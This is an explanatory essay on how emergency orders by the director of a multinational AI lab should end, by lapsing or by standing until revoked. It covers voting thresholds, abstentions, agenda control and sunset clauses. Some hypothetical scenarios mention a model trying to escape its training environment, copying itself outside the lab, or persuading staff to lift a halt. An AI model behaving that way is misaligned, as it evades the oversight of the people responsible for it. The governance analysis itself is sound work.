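# Emergency orders by the director of a joint AI lab: should they lapse unless member states confirm them, or stand unless states revoke them?

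## What are the two designs, and where would a joint AI lab use them?

A joint AI lab is a research organisation that several states found, pay for and govern together to build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. People often compare the idea to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states set up in the 1950s, and one argument for both is that the machines cost too much for any one member. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, the Chinese share at 15 and the EU's at 5. They conclude that mid-sized economies can reach the frontier only by pooling computers, researchers and data. Others want a joint lab for safety. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global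 AI Challenges*, proposed that states confine very high-risk AI to an international joint lab and leave the key political decisions to a council.

No lab of this kind is running yet. The closest is EFAI, the European Future AI Lab, which seven European countries launched in Paris at the start of December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes it as a public-private venture. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports private commitments of €800 million over five years, alongside public computing time. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027. In February, Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (2026) described what seems to be the same project, before its planners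 had settled its funding, location or leadership.

Suppose a joint AI lab has 15 member states. Each state sends a representative with one vote to a council, which appoints a director to run the lab from day to day. The representatives need instructions from their capitals before they vote, and some dangers would not leave time for that. The founders can therefore let the director issue emergency orders, which are binding decisions the director makes alone, before the member states have voted, because waiting would be dangerous. The founders must also settle how long an order lasts if the states meet but decide nothing about it.

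### Three orders a director might give

Suppose engineers notice during a training run that the half-trained model is trying to break out of its training environment, and the director pauses the run. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives such an escape attempt as an example of a danger that can arise before training ends, in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a set of proposals for a government project to build human-level AI. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that stopping a single run is technically simple, but getting permission takes time. A pause leaves hardware idle and delays the model, though engineers can normally save the model's state and resume from the same point later.

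Another emergency might involve a deployed model that ministries and companies in the member states use every day. Its operators find signs that an outsider has taken control of some of the running copies, and the director cuts the model off from all outside networks. Everyone who relied on it loses access immediately. This order therefore hurts the member states sooner than a pause in a training run would, and some of them will want the model back before the investigation ends. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) includes shutdown protocols and circuit breakers among the technical tools that would be needed to respond to an AI crisis.

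An order can also permit something. Suppose attackers are using AI to break into electricity networks across several member states. The lab has a new model that could find and fix the security flaws faster than any human team, but the council has not approved it for use because the safety tests are unfinished. The director orders its deployment anyway. If that proves a mistake, a later vote can switch the model off but cannot undo what it did in the meantime or retrieve a stolen copy.

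The pause and the disconnection are halting orders, which stop or restrict something. The deployment is an enabling order, which permits something that the lab's rules otherwise forbid. A treaty could treat the two kinds alike or set a different rule for each.

### What the clause has to settle

Under the lapse rule, an emergency order expires at a deadline unless the council confirms it. Under the continuation rule, the order stays in force unless the council revokes it. The founders of a joint AI lab would face much the same choice as the drafters of international commodity agreements did.

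The two rules differ in their default, which is what happens to the order when the council takes no decision. Suppose that any decision needs eight votes. After the director pauses the training run, seven states back the pause, six want the run restarted, and two have no instructions, so neither side has eight votes. Under the lapse rule, training resumes at the deadline, although more states favoured the pause than opposed it. Under the continuation rule, the run stays paused, and it would stay paused even if seven states wanted it restarted and only six backed the pause.

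The same clause needs a confirmation deadline, the time the council has to vote before the default applies. The deadline can matter more than the default. Under a lapse rule with a ninety-day deadline, the director's order may stand for all ninety days, while under a continuation rule it may last only one night if the council meets the next morning and can revoke it by simple majority. Where orders continue by default, an order remains in force after the deadline passes, so the deadline is useful mainly because it makes the council meet and vote.

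The effect of each design also depends on the majority, the number of votes a decision needs. Requiring a larger majority makes an order more likely to lapse if states have to confirm it, and more likely to stand if they have to revoke it. If a treaty required unanimity for revocation, one state could keep the order in force against the wishes of the other 14. One state's power to keep a measure in force by blocking the decision that would end it is called a reverse veto.

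The last choice is whether a refusal to ratify has consequences for the director, which could range from a duty to explain to dismissal. Under the lapse rule, an order ends if the council votes against it or if the council fails to decide, perhaps because two delegations are still waiting for instructions from their ministers. Only a vote shows that the states judged the order and rejected it, so drafters who want a refusal to have consequences have to distinguish the two in the text. Drafters also have to settle what happens to things already done under the order, such as the contracts the lab broke when it disconnected the model.

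Both designs let member states vote only after an order takes effect. Under prior approval the vote comes first, and silence blocks the action because nothing happens until the council agrees. Hastings-Woodhouse uses prior approval for an AI project's ordinary decisions. The project's board would vote by supermajority at several checkpoints, which could fall before the main training phase, after it, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gains access to further systems or data. An order to deploy an unapproved model is an exception to this kind of rule. Later ratification gives the states weaker control, because the model has already acted by the time they vote and they can only decide whether it should continue.

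A design between these two is also possible. Wilkinson and colleagues want national governments to create crisis decision powers with triggers defined in advance. A council could do the same for its director by approving a class of orders beforehand and leaving the director to judge only whether the trigger has occurred. The default would still matter, because somebody has to decide when the emergency is over.

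### A draft treaty that contains both

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with clauses of both kinds. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that AI far beyond human ability could wipe out humanity. The draft, dated November 2025, would halt frontier AI development rather than create a joint lab. The parties would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what had already been used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and would supervise runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues mention a joint global project as one of the rival plans. They consider a halt the only acceptable plan, but allow that a globally monitored project might be among the conditions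 for lifting the halt later.

The draft's institutions are still familiar. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, sets policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body below it monitors chips, training runs and research. The Executive Council appoints the Technical Body's head, the Director-General, for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them.

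Article III contains a lapse rule. If inaction poses a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the caps on training computation, the boundaries of restricted research, or the size above which chip clusters need monitoring. That size is set at the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The old limits return after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves the change. Each member can veto approval, so both governments have to agree.

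Under Article IV, by contrast, if monitoring turns up worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can pause one training run or a whole class of runs "until it deems it safe" for training to proceed. The pause has no expiry date, and the Executive Council need not confirm it. But Article III gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. This is an unusually weak continuation rule, because either of the two states can revoke a pause alone.

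One government alone can therefore end either measure. The clauses have different effects only if Washington and Beijing both do nothing. In that case, by day thirty-one the changed limit has lapsed, but the paused run is still paused.

In their commentary on Article III, Scher and colleagues do not explain why they chose thirty days or why a changed limit should expire when a pause does not. They warn that many of the numbers in the draft are only best guesses. One possible reason for treating the two differently is that a new limit changes the rules for every lab in every member state, and governments may reasonably want to adopt such broad rules themselves, while a pause applies existing rules to a particular case. But the draft's wording weakens this reason, because a pause on a whole "class of training runs" could reach nearly as far as a new limit.

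The draft leaves gaps that the founders of a joint lab would want to close. Article III does not say whether a member can veto a changed limit within the thirty days, or whether the Director-General can issue the same change again on day thirty-one. Its wording covers looser limits as well as tighter ones, so the thirty-day power could also be used for enabling orders. The article also does not link the rejection of an order to the recall of the Director-General who issued it. Recall appears to require council consensus. If so, either government could strike down an order alone but would need the other's agreement to recall the Director-General.

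A joint lab could not copy these clauses unchanged. A veto for every member would be much harder for the director to work with if there were 15 members rather than two, because the director would have to satisfy the most reluctant of 15 governments each time. The director would also be giving orders to the lab's own staff, whereas MIRI's technical body would give orders to other people's labs on the territory of sovereign states and would need those states to enforce them.

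### What the joint-lab proposals provide

Proposals for actual joint labs contain less on this point. Abecassis and colleagues want governance that allows rapid decisions without the long search for consensus that slowed some earlier multinational projects. They recommend combining oversight by member states with "operational autonomy for appointed leadership". An emergency power would fit this arrangement well, but their blueprint doesn't include one. The omission is understandable, since the blueprint is a short memo that makes the case for a partnership and leaves the founders free to make their own choices.

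Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is more concrete and includes a draft treaty in plain English. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The project is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that states created to run communications satellites. Members get votes according to how much they invest, and the United States holds 52 per cent. Most decisions need a simple majority, but deploying a model needs two-thirds of the votes and, in the main proposal, the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty makes no exception for emergencies, so a director who wanted to use an unapproved model to defend the power grid from an attack would have to wait for the vote.

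The same proposal handles shutdowns differently, by giving the leaders of all the founding members access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought intends the switches to guard against an American takeover of the project, but a founder could presumably use one in a safety emergency too. Each government, rather than a director, would then be able to order a shutdown on its own, and the draft treaty has no rule on how long the shutdown lasts or who may end it.

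Another proposal, summarised by PYMNTS, models its governance on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens. It also discusses contingency measures for global security threats that might emerge from AI development. These are more relevant to emergency orders, but they are not a rule about votes and deadlines.

Part of the explanation may be that people who design AI institutions think first about powers and only later about how those powers end. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that early work on treaties restricting AI naturally concentrated on the restrictions rather than on how they would end. Finke considers a fixed term followed by a conference where the signatories vote on an extension, which amounts to a lapse rule for a whole treaty. A fixed term is easy to verify and has good precedent, but developers who expect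 no renewal can use it to prepare to speed up afterwards. A team inside a joint lab that expected a pause to lapse could do the same on a smaller scale.

The most detailed emergency procedure in this literature is for a national project. Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the United States government alone runs AGI development, and would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run. The request goes to a single point of contact. Senior staff take turns in this role, and whoever holds it stays away from the model so that the model cannot persuade them to call off the halt. Within the hour, the staff might have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. If the threat looks credible, the matter reaches the board and a senior executive-branch official several hours later. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people, so this is a lapse rule with a series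 of short deadlines.

But Hastings-Woodhouse also requires the technical team to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, before training resumes. This suggests that the pause continues by default. The board makes the final decision to extend the pause or restart the run. If its members split evenly, the sign-off rule would restart the run but the safety-case rule would keep it stopped, and the procedure does not specify which rule prevails.

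## How does the meaning of silence change the votes an order needs?

In the example of the paused training run, neither side had eight votes because two states had no instructions. If those two had voted, one side would have reached eight, and the default would not have mattered.

The same is true of any council in which everyone votes, as long as the thresholds match. Suppose that in a council of n members, an order survives under the lapse rule if at least k members vote for it, and under the continuation rule unless at least r members vote against it. If everyone votes yes or no, the two rules give the same result on every possible vote exactly when r = n − k + 1. An order with k supporters has n − k opponents and survives under the lapse rule, so for the continuation rule to agree, r must be larger than n − k. An order with k − 1 supporters has n − k + 1 opponents and lapses, so r must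 also be no larger than n − k + 1.

If a lab has 15 members and confirming an order takes eight votes, the matching number to revoke it is also eight. If confirmation takes ten votes, the matching number is six, because six opponents leave at most nine supporters. If confirmation must be unanimous, the matching rule lets any single member revoke the order.

A negotiator who changes the default but keeps the same supermajority also makes an order much harder to defeat. Suppose a draft requires ten votes of 15 to confirm an order, and a negotiator proposes that the order instead stand unless ten states revoke it. If all 15 states vote, with seven supporting the order and eight opposing it, the order lapses under the old text but stands under the new one.

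Once the thresholds match, the two rules produce different outcomes only when somebody does not vote. A state may abstain or stay away, or the council may never vote because nobody convened it or whoever controls the agenda left the order off.

### Abstentions and empty chairs

Suppose six of 15 states vote for an order, five vote against it and four abstain, and any decision takes eight votes. Under the lapse rule, the order lapses because it is two votes short of confirmation, although more states supported it than opposed it. Under the continuation rule, it stands because its opponents are three votes short of revoking it. An abstention therefore has the effect of a "no" under the lapse rule and of a "yes" under the continuation rule, whatever the abstaining government meant by it. An absence has the same effect, so if the council never meets, the order lapses under the first rule and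 stands under the second.

In October 2024, EU governments voted on the European Commission's proposed tariffs on Chinese electric cars under a rule that let the tariffs pass unless enough states opposed them. Ten states voted in favour, five voted against and 12 abstained (Hogg 2024, *The EU has voted in favor of massive tariffs on Chinese EVs*). Opponents needed at least 15 states with 65 per cent of the EU's population to block the tariffs, so the Commission could go ahead. Spain abstained, although its prime minister had asked the Commission to reconsider a month earlier. PISM's *In Landmark Decision, EU to Impose Definitive Tariffs on Chinese EVs* (2024) notes that the abstentions in practice worked as votes in favour. If the Commission had needed 15 states in favour, the same votes would have defeated the tariffs.

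Counting only the votes cast is one way to stop an abstention from helping either side. If six states support the order and five oppose it, the order is confirmed under the lapse rule and not revoked under the continuation rule. The two rules again give the same result unless the vote is tied or never takes place. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) would have made this change in the appeal committee, where member states vote a second time on contested Commission measures. Abstaining and absent states count for neither side there, but they are included in the total from which the majority is calculated. Votes can therefore end in "no opinion", which leaves the decision to the Commission. This happened with only 36 of 1,726 opinions across all the committees in 2015, but it is normal on contested matters. Of the 40 cases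 that went to the appeal committee between 2011 and 2015, 36 ended with no opinion there too.

The Commission wanted to count abstaining states as not taking part, and to require that a majority of members cast a vote. It gave up in February 2025. Maastricht University's *The Proposal to Reform Comitology is Dead. Long Live Comitology!* (2025) quotes the Commission's brief explanation that it saw "no foreseeable agreement".

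A minimum turnout of this sort means that not voting can again change the result. Suppose the lab's council decides by a majority of votes cast, provided that at least eight of the 15 members vote. Seven states want to revoke an order, six want to keep it and two abstain. The six would lose if they voted, but if they walk out, only seven votes remain, so the vote is invalid and the order stands under the continuation rule. Under the lapse rule, an order's opponents could do the same to block a vote to confirm it.

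### How often the default decides

A simple model illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose each of the 15 members independently favours the order with probability 0.5, opposes it with probability 0.25 and abstains with probability 0.25. The numbers of votes for and against then each follow a binomial distribution with 15 trials, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 respectively. If the order lapses unless eight members confirm it, its chance of surviving is exactly 50 per cent, because eight or more votes in favour are as likely as seven or fewer. If it stands unless eight members vote to revoke it, its chance of surviving is 98.3 per cent.

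The same governments with the same opinions keep the order half the time under the lapse rule and nearly always under the continuation rule. The 48-percentage-point difference is the chance that neither side gets eight votes.

Each row below pairs a threshold for confirming an order with the threshold for revoking it that would give the same result if no state abstained. The middle column of percentages shows the order's chance of surviving if every state voted, assuming the abstaining states would have split two to one in favour, like the rest.

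| Votes to confirm | Votes to revoke | Order survives, lapse rule | Order survives, everyone votes | Order survives, continuation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 84.9% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 8 | 50.0% | 91.2% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 6 | 15.1% | 61.8% | 85.2% |
| 12 | 4 | 1.8% | 20.9% | 46.1% |

In the first three rows, abstentions distort the result more under the lapse rule. When eight votes are needed to confirm or revoke, abstentions lower the order's chance of surviving by 41 percentage points under the lapse rule and raise it by only seven under the continuation rule. In the last row, where four opponents are enough to revoke, abstentions distort the result more under the continuation rule, raising the order's chance by 25 points, compared with a 19-point drop under the lapse rule. The pattern with eight votes also depends on the order being popular. If each member opposes the order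 with probability 0.5 and favours it with probability 0.25, the order survives 1.7 per cent of the time under the lapse rule and 50 per cent under the continuation rule.

The figures so far assume that members decide independently, but states often vote in blocs. If the 15 members form five blocs of three, each voting as one with the original probabilities, the order still survives half the time under the lapse rule but only 90 per cent of the time under the continuation rule. If all 15 always vote alike, the figures are 50 and 75 per cent. Bloc voting therefore narrows the gap between the two rules, while a shared failure to vote widens it. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the council can't meet in time, perhaps because the emergency has taken down its communications, the survival rate drops to 45 per cent under the lapse rule and barely changes under the continuation rule.

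The model also fixes the chance of an abstention in advance, whereas real governments know what effect abstaining will have. A government that wants an order to end but would rather not be seen opposing it can abstain under the lapse rule. Under the continuation rule, it has to vote against the order or accept it. Some of the 12 governments that abstained on the car tariffs might have taken a side if their abstentions had blocked the measure. So the model probably overstates the gap between the two rules for governments that care about the outcome. It is more realistic for those that are indifferent or still waiting for instructions.

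### A council of two

The matching formula also covers a council of two members with vetoes, like the American and Chinese one in MIRI's draft treaty. If an order needs both members' approval to survive, k is 2 and the matching r is 1, so either member can revoke it. Each member can approve, object or stay silent, which makes nine combinations. In five of them at least one member objects, and the order ends under either rule. In one, both members approve, and the order stands under either rule. The default matters only in the other three, where one member approves and the other is silent (which can happen two ways) or both are silent. In those cases the order lapses if it needs confirmation and stands if it needs revocation.

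With the probabilities used above, the order stays in force 25 per cent of the time under the lapse rule and 56 per cent under the continuation rule. But two governments that each keep an ambassador on permanent call may rarely be silent by accident, so one that says nothing before the deadline has probably chosen not to respond.

Requiring consensus can do more damage here than the choice of default. If the two governments must agree to confirm an order, either can end it, but if they must agree to revoke it, each has a reverse veto and can keep the order in force. Requiring consensus to revoke therefore makes the rules differ even when both governments vote, because one approval and one objection end an order that needs confirmation but leave standing an order that needs revocation.

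### Seventeen abstentions in The Hague

Large numbers of abstentions do occur in practice. In March 2021 Russia asked the 41-member Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to add a separate agenda item on a draft decision about Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons. The proposal failed. The OPCW's *Report of the Ninety-Sixth Session of the Executive Council* (2021) records five votes in favour (China, Iran, Kenya, Pakistan and Russia), 18 against and 17 abstentions. Cameroon, the remaining member, does not appear in the count.

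Under the opposite default, the item would have gone on the agenda unless the council voted to keep it off. The 18 opponents would have fallen short of both the 21 votes needed for a majority of all members and the 28 needed for two-thirds, so Russia would have got its item onto the agenda with five supporters. The comparison has limits, since this was a dispute about an agenda and the 17 members who abstained could do so knowing the proposal would fail anyway. Still, more than two-fifths of the council took no side on a subject as serious as chemical weapons.

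A later vote in the same session was much closer. The draft decision concerned the police use of aerosols that act on the central nervous system. FDD's *OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021), a memo from an American advocacy think tank, explains that a decision of substance needs the support of two-thirds of all 41 members, so an abstention can have the same effect as a vote against. The decision received 28 votes in favour, the smallest number that reaches two-thirds, with three against and ten abstentions. Shortly before, Russia had moved to postpone the decision to the next session and lost by 27 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The 27 states that opposed postponement all voted for the decision, and Senegal, which had abstained on postponement, added the 28th vote. If Senegal had abstained again, the decision would have failed with 27 votes in favour and three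 against. Under the matching rule for blocking, opponents would have needed 14 votes to stop it.

Russia's motion to postpone shows that timing can also decide whether an order survives. Under a lapse rule, opponents can end an order by delaying the vote past the confirmation deadline. Under a continuation rule, delay helps the order's supporters, and a chair who sympathises with the director can protect the order by never scheduling a vote. A treaty can guard against both kinds of delay by giving a small group of members the right to force a vote before the deadline.

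### Who proposes, and what happens if the answer is no

Whoever controls the agenda also decides what the states vote on. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses a public agency that wants the largest possible budget and puts a single proposal to the voters. The voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, the budget reverts to a level fixed by law, which economists call the reversion point. The worse the reversion point is for the voters, the larger the budget the agency can get them to accept.

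The same reasoning applies to a director who wants a long pause and asks the council to confirm it for a set number of further days. Suppose confirmation takes eight of 15 votes. When members are ranked by the length of pause they want, the eighth is in the middle. Suppose this member wants 30 days and likes other lengths less the further they are from 30. If training restarts at once after a refusal, this member finds 60 days no worse than zero, so the director can get 60. If the pause instead continues for 20 days after a refusal, the director can get only 40, and if it continues for 30 days, the director can get no more than 30.

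The lapse rule can therefore be weaker than it looks. The director must ask the states to confirm the order, but if a lapse would be a disaster, they may have to accept an order that goes further than they want. Romer and Rosenthal raised the same worry about American "sunset" bills, under which government programmes would be reviewed from a zero budget every five years. They suggested that the threat of a zero budget could strengthen agencies running programmes that Congress would not dare to close.

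Letting orders stand by default is not necessarily safer than letting them lapse. If an order runs indefinitely and only the director may propose changes, the director has no reason to propose any, and the states get something worse than a 60-day pause. The right to propose other terms helps the member in the middle. If any state can propose a 30-day pause, a majority prefers it to both an immediate restart and an endless pause, so the default matters much less, at least when everyone votes.

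A change in Oregon's school budget law provides a real-world test of the theory. Voters there had to approve any school budget above the amount a district could levy without a vote. That fallback depended on what the district had spent in 1916 and was often zero. From 1987, it was at least the previous year's spending. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) compared budgets under the two rules and found that the change sharply limited school authorities' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with a low fallback. Two of the three had devised the theory they were testing, but the change in the law gave them a clean comparison. Governments on a council can demand a different text more easily than voters in a referendum can, so the effect on a lab's council would probably be smaller.

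A director who can keep making new proposals may not need a bad fallback. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, each adapted to the result of the last vote. The setter ends up with its favourite outcome whatever the initial default was. This result depends on a condition that holds when there are many possible policies, as when members are dividing up resources. The director would have little room to use this strategy in a yes-or-no vote on one pause, but plenty if the vote were on a package that also covered computing time and access to the model.

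The default also affects what members can demand from each other in return for their votes. In *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014) studied two parties that divide a budget in every period between a public good and payments to themselves. A randomly chosen party makes an offer, which the other accepts or refuses. In one version, a refusal cuts spending on the public good to zero. The responding party then has no bargaining power, and the proposer spends too little on the public good and keeps the rest. In the other version, a refusal leaves spending at the last agreed level, which economists call an endogenous status quo because earlier decisions set it. The responding party can then refuse without losing that spending. The proposer also has a reason to keep spending on the public good high, because that level will protect it if it is the responder next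 time.

Duffy and Kim (2023), in *Public good bargaining under mandatory and discretionary rules*, tested this with 150 students, who bargained in pairs over 100 points a round. When a refusal emptied the shared account, responders accepted 89 per cent of offers. When the last agreement carried over instead, pairs with the same preferences accepted 77 per cent. Accepted offers put an average of 47 points into the shared account under the first rule and 57 under the second. The efficient level was 65.

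On a lab's council, the members who can accept the default outcome are the ones who can comfortably withhold their votes. If seven states want to confirm a pause and an eighth would not mind a restart, the eighth can use the lapse rule to ask for something in return for its vote, such as a larger share of the lab's computing time. Under the continuation rule, the states that want a restart have to offer concessions to win votes for revoking the pause.

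That creates a temptation to overreach. When the two parties in the model of Bowen and colleagues value the public good very differently, the one that values it more may push spending above the efficient level because it expects the other to pay it later to reduce spending. Under a continuation rule, a state with influence over the director might likewise press for a broader pause than it wants, then trade part of it away. On average, the students did not overreach. In the version with sharply different preferences, the theory predicted that proposers who valued the public good more would put about 84 points into the shared account, above the efficient 80, but their accepted offers averaged 72.

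## What are the arguments for each default?

Either default would work for a council that always voted on time, with every member taking a side, provided the voting thresholds matched. The dispute is over who should be disadvantaged when a council fails to decide. The lapse rule disadvantages the director and the states that support the order, because the order ends, while the continuation rule disadvantages the states that object, because it stays in force.

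### Who should have to find the votes?

The usual argument for lapse is that anyone who takes an exceptional power should have to win consent to keep it. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, applies this to American law. A permanent law stays in force until Congress repeals it, while a law with a sunset provision ends on a set date unless Congress renews it. Legislators find it easier to do nothing than to act, and Lauenroth wants their inaction to end the power rather than extend it.

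One of Lauenroth's arguments is that if a power has an expiry date, a simple majority can end it by declining to renew it. Without an expiry date, Congress can take back a power it has granted by statute only by passing another statute, which the president can veto, under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling. Ending a power that the president wants to keep therefore takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2020, for example, President Trump vetoed a resolution to withdraw American forces from unauthorised hostilities against Iran.

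This argument is weaker for a joint lab, because the director can't veto the council's decisions. If eight of 15 members can revoke an order, its opponents need no more votes under the continuation rule than its supporters need under the lapse rule. The problem returns if the treaty requires unanimity to revoke, because any one state can then block revocation, as the American president can with a veto. But the founders could fix that by lowering the threshold for revocation, without changing the default.

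Lauenroth's point about timidity applies better to a joint lab. During the Libya air campaign of 2011, senior members of Congress who privately agreed with President Obama's decision criticised it in public and refused to bring it to a vote. Lauenroth argues that a sunset makes such avoidance harder, because doing nothing becomes a decision with a visible result. But the same episode can also support letting orders stand unless revoked. If the campaign had needed confirmation, leaders who wanted it to continue might still have let it lapse to avoid the vote. A government that welcomes the director's pause might likewise let it lapse because its own technology companies hate it.

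Lauenroth accepts that a dysfunctional Congress might let a useful power expire, but considers this an ordinary risk of democracy, outweighed by the benefits of debate. The risk is easier to accept for a surveillance law, which Congress can pass again the following week, than for an order holding back a model that is trying to escape.

### What the director knows

The director can read the lab's logs and question its engineers every day, while most governments will see only a summary. If orders lapse unless confirmed, the director has to tell the states enough to win their votes, whereas a director whose orders stand unless revoked can keep them in force while telling the states very little.

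A deadline may also make the director's staff work harder to establish the facts. In a 2004 plan for emergency powers, the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman made this argument about detention after a terrorist attack. Under the plan, security services could hold suspects on weak evidence for 45 days and would then have to justify each detention to a judge. In *This Is Not a War*, a reply to his critics that year, Ackerman conceded that any such number is somewhat arbitrary. But he thought that if the services had found no proper grounds by then, there were almost certainly none to find. A lab's engineers could similarly use a pause to work out what the model had been doing, and a fixed date would stop them putting the work off.

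Some evidence suggests that expiry dates shift power even when nothing expires. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes a study of American state governments in which periodic review gave legislatures a bargaining tool against boards and agencies. The threat to let an agency expire made the legislature's veto credible and gave legislators influence over the agency's agenda.

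The director might also have a personal reason to let an order run on. If training restarts too early and something goes wrong, everyone will know who lifted the pause, while the harm from restarting a month too late is harder to see. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, saw the same imbalance in counter-terrorism, where politicians suffer more for a second attack than for violating innocent people's rights. Cole used the point against Ackerman, arguing that legislators share the president's incentives and so have little reason to correct him. The states on a lab's council have more reason to object, because every government that loses money or access during a pause has a vote, whereas people detained after an attack usually have few supporters in the legislature.

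A director who needs votes to keep an order in force has a reason to stress the evidence of danger and play down the doubts. Ackerman wanted an explicit ban on official disinformation during emergencies, since an executive free to mislead could trick the political minority into prolonging the emergency powers. His plan also gave minority parties special access to information about how the emergency was going and the right to publish it. A lab treaty could similarly let any member send its own engineers to inspect the logs. Inspections would make votes better informed under either default, so the director's advantage in information is only partly a reason to prefer one over the other.

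### Would states join without an expiry date?

Before a government signs the treaty, its lawyers will want to know how long the director can bind it without its agreement. A lapse rule limits this to a set number of days, at least if the director can't reissue the order, while under a continuation rule it depends on how the other members vote. Supporters of lapse argue that some states would join only under a lapse rule.

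*Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) explains why an expiry date might win over reluctant voters. Opponents know they will get a second chance to fight the measure, and that its supporters will then have to make the case for renewing it. Supporters may accept the date because they expect the measure to work well enough to survive. To test whether expiry dates win people over, Underhill and Ayres asked 1,639 American adults to read about a proposed law on either drug overdoses or the health of people insured through Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Some versions of the law had no expiry date, some had a fixed one, and in others expiry depended on the results of an evaluation.

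Underhill and Ayres surveyed members of the public about domestic policy and found that expiry dates did not raise support for laws overall. Expiry dates made liberals more willing to back conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to back liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect, because one side compromises and gets nothing in return. The survey is weak evidence of how a foreign ministry would read a treaty, but it gives the founders a reason to ask prospective members what they would insist on, rather than assume that an expiry date will persuade them to join.

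If expiry dates do win consent, they may also lead legislators to accept excessive powers. Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that cautious American legislators accept broader security laws because the laws are supposed to be temporary, and that the excessive powers last because the legislature fails to correct them when the expiry date arrives. Something similar may have happened in Australia, where the government introduced a bill on questioning and detention in March 2002. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) recounts that the original bill covered children as young as ten and allowed indefinite detention in rolling two-day periods. Long debate and committee scrutiny removed some of the worst parts, and Parliament added a sunset clause, but the regime's basic problem remained.

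In a lab treaty, the equivalent mistake would be to let the director order "any necessary measure" on the grounds that no order could last more than 30 days without a vote. But Berman's warning and the argument about joining both assume that an expiry date reassures governments. If it does little to reassure them, it gives them little reason to join, but it is also unlikely to lead them to grant the director too much power.

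### Ackerman's escalator

The best-known design for a lapse rule comes from Ackerman's "emergency constitution", which he wrote after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Despite its name, the plan would be an ordinary statute in the United States. Its central device, the "supermajoritarian escalator", requires a larger majority each time the legislature extends the emergency.

Under Ackerman's scheme, an emergency can begin only after a major attack, not on a warning of one. The president may act alone very briefly before Congress votes. A simple majority can then keep the emergency going for the first two or three months. Extending it for two more months requires 60 per cent of the votes, the next two months require 70 per cent, and every extension after that requires 80 per cent. Ackerman borrowed the rising majority from South Africa's constitution. Cole estimated that few emergencies would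 last beyond six or seven months under these rules.

In a 2015 Huffington Post article, written after the attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, Ackerman proposed giving the president more time. The president could declare an emergency for 60 days without a vote. A majority of both houses could then extend it by 60 days, and further extensions would need majorities of 60, 70 and finally 80 per cent.

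The table applies the 2015 version to a council of 15, taking percentages of the full membership. The last column gives the chance of winning each vote if each member independently supports the order with probability 0.8 (an average of 12 supporters).

| Days since the order | Majority needed | Votes in favour | Members who can end it by withholding support | Chance of winning the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
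| 1–60 | None | None | None | No vote |
| 61–120 | Simple majority | 8 | 8 | 99.6% |
| 121–180 | 60% | 9 | 7 | 98.2% |
| 181–240 | 70% | 11 | 5 | 83.6% |
| 241 onwards, every 60 days | 80% | 12 | 4 | 64.8% |

Even an order this popular would fail about one time in three when it first needed 12 votes. Ackerman meant renewal to get harder. He expected Congress to rally behind the president after an attack, so the first vote would prove little, but later votes would let a minority end the emergency once the shock had worn off. The president would also need Congress to vote every two months, whereas under America's existing emergencies law a president loses nothing if Congress skips its review.

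Cole thought Ackerman's escalator might well end emergencies on time, but he doubted that duration was the right concern. If 79 per cent of the legislature believes that the danger continues, the other 21 per cent can still end the emergency. Ackerman assumed that frightened majorities exaggerate threats, and Cole replied that a minority in denial may underestimate them. Some dangers also last for years. More than two years after the September 11 attacks, Osama bin Laden was still free and the government was still cancelling flights. A lab could face the same problem if a model had copied itself to computers outside the lab's control, because engineers might spend years looking for the copies.

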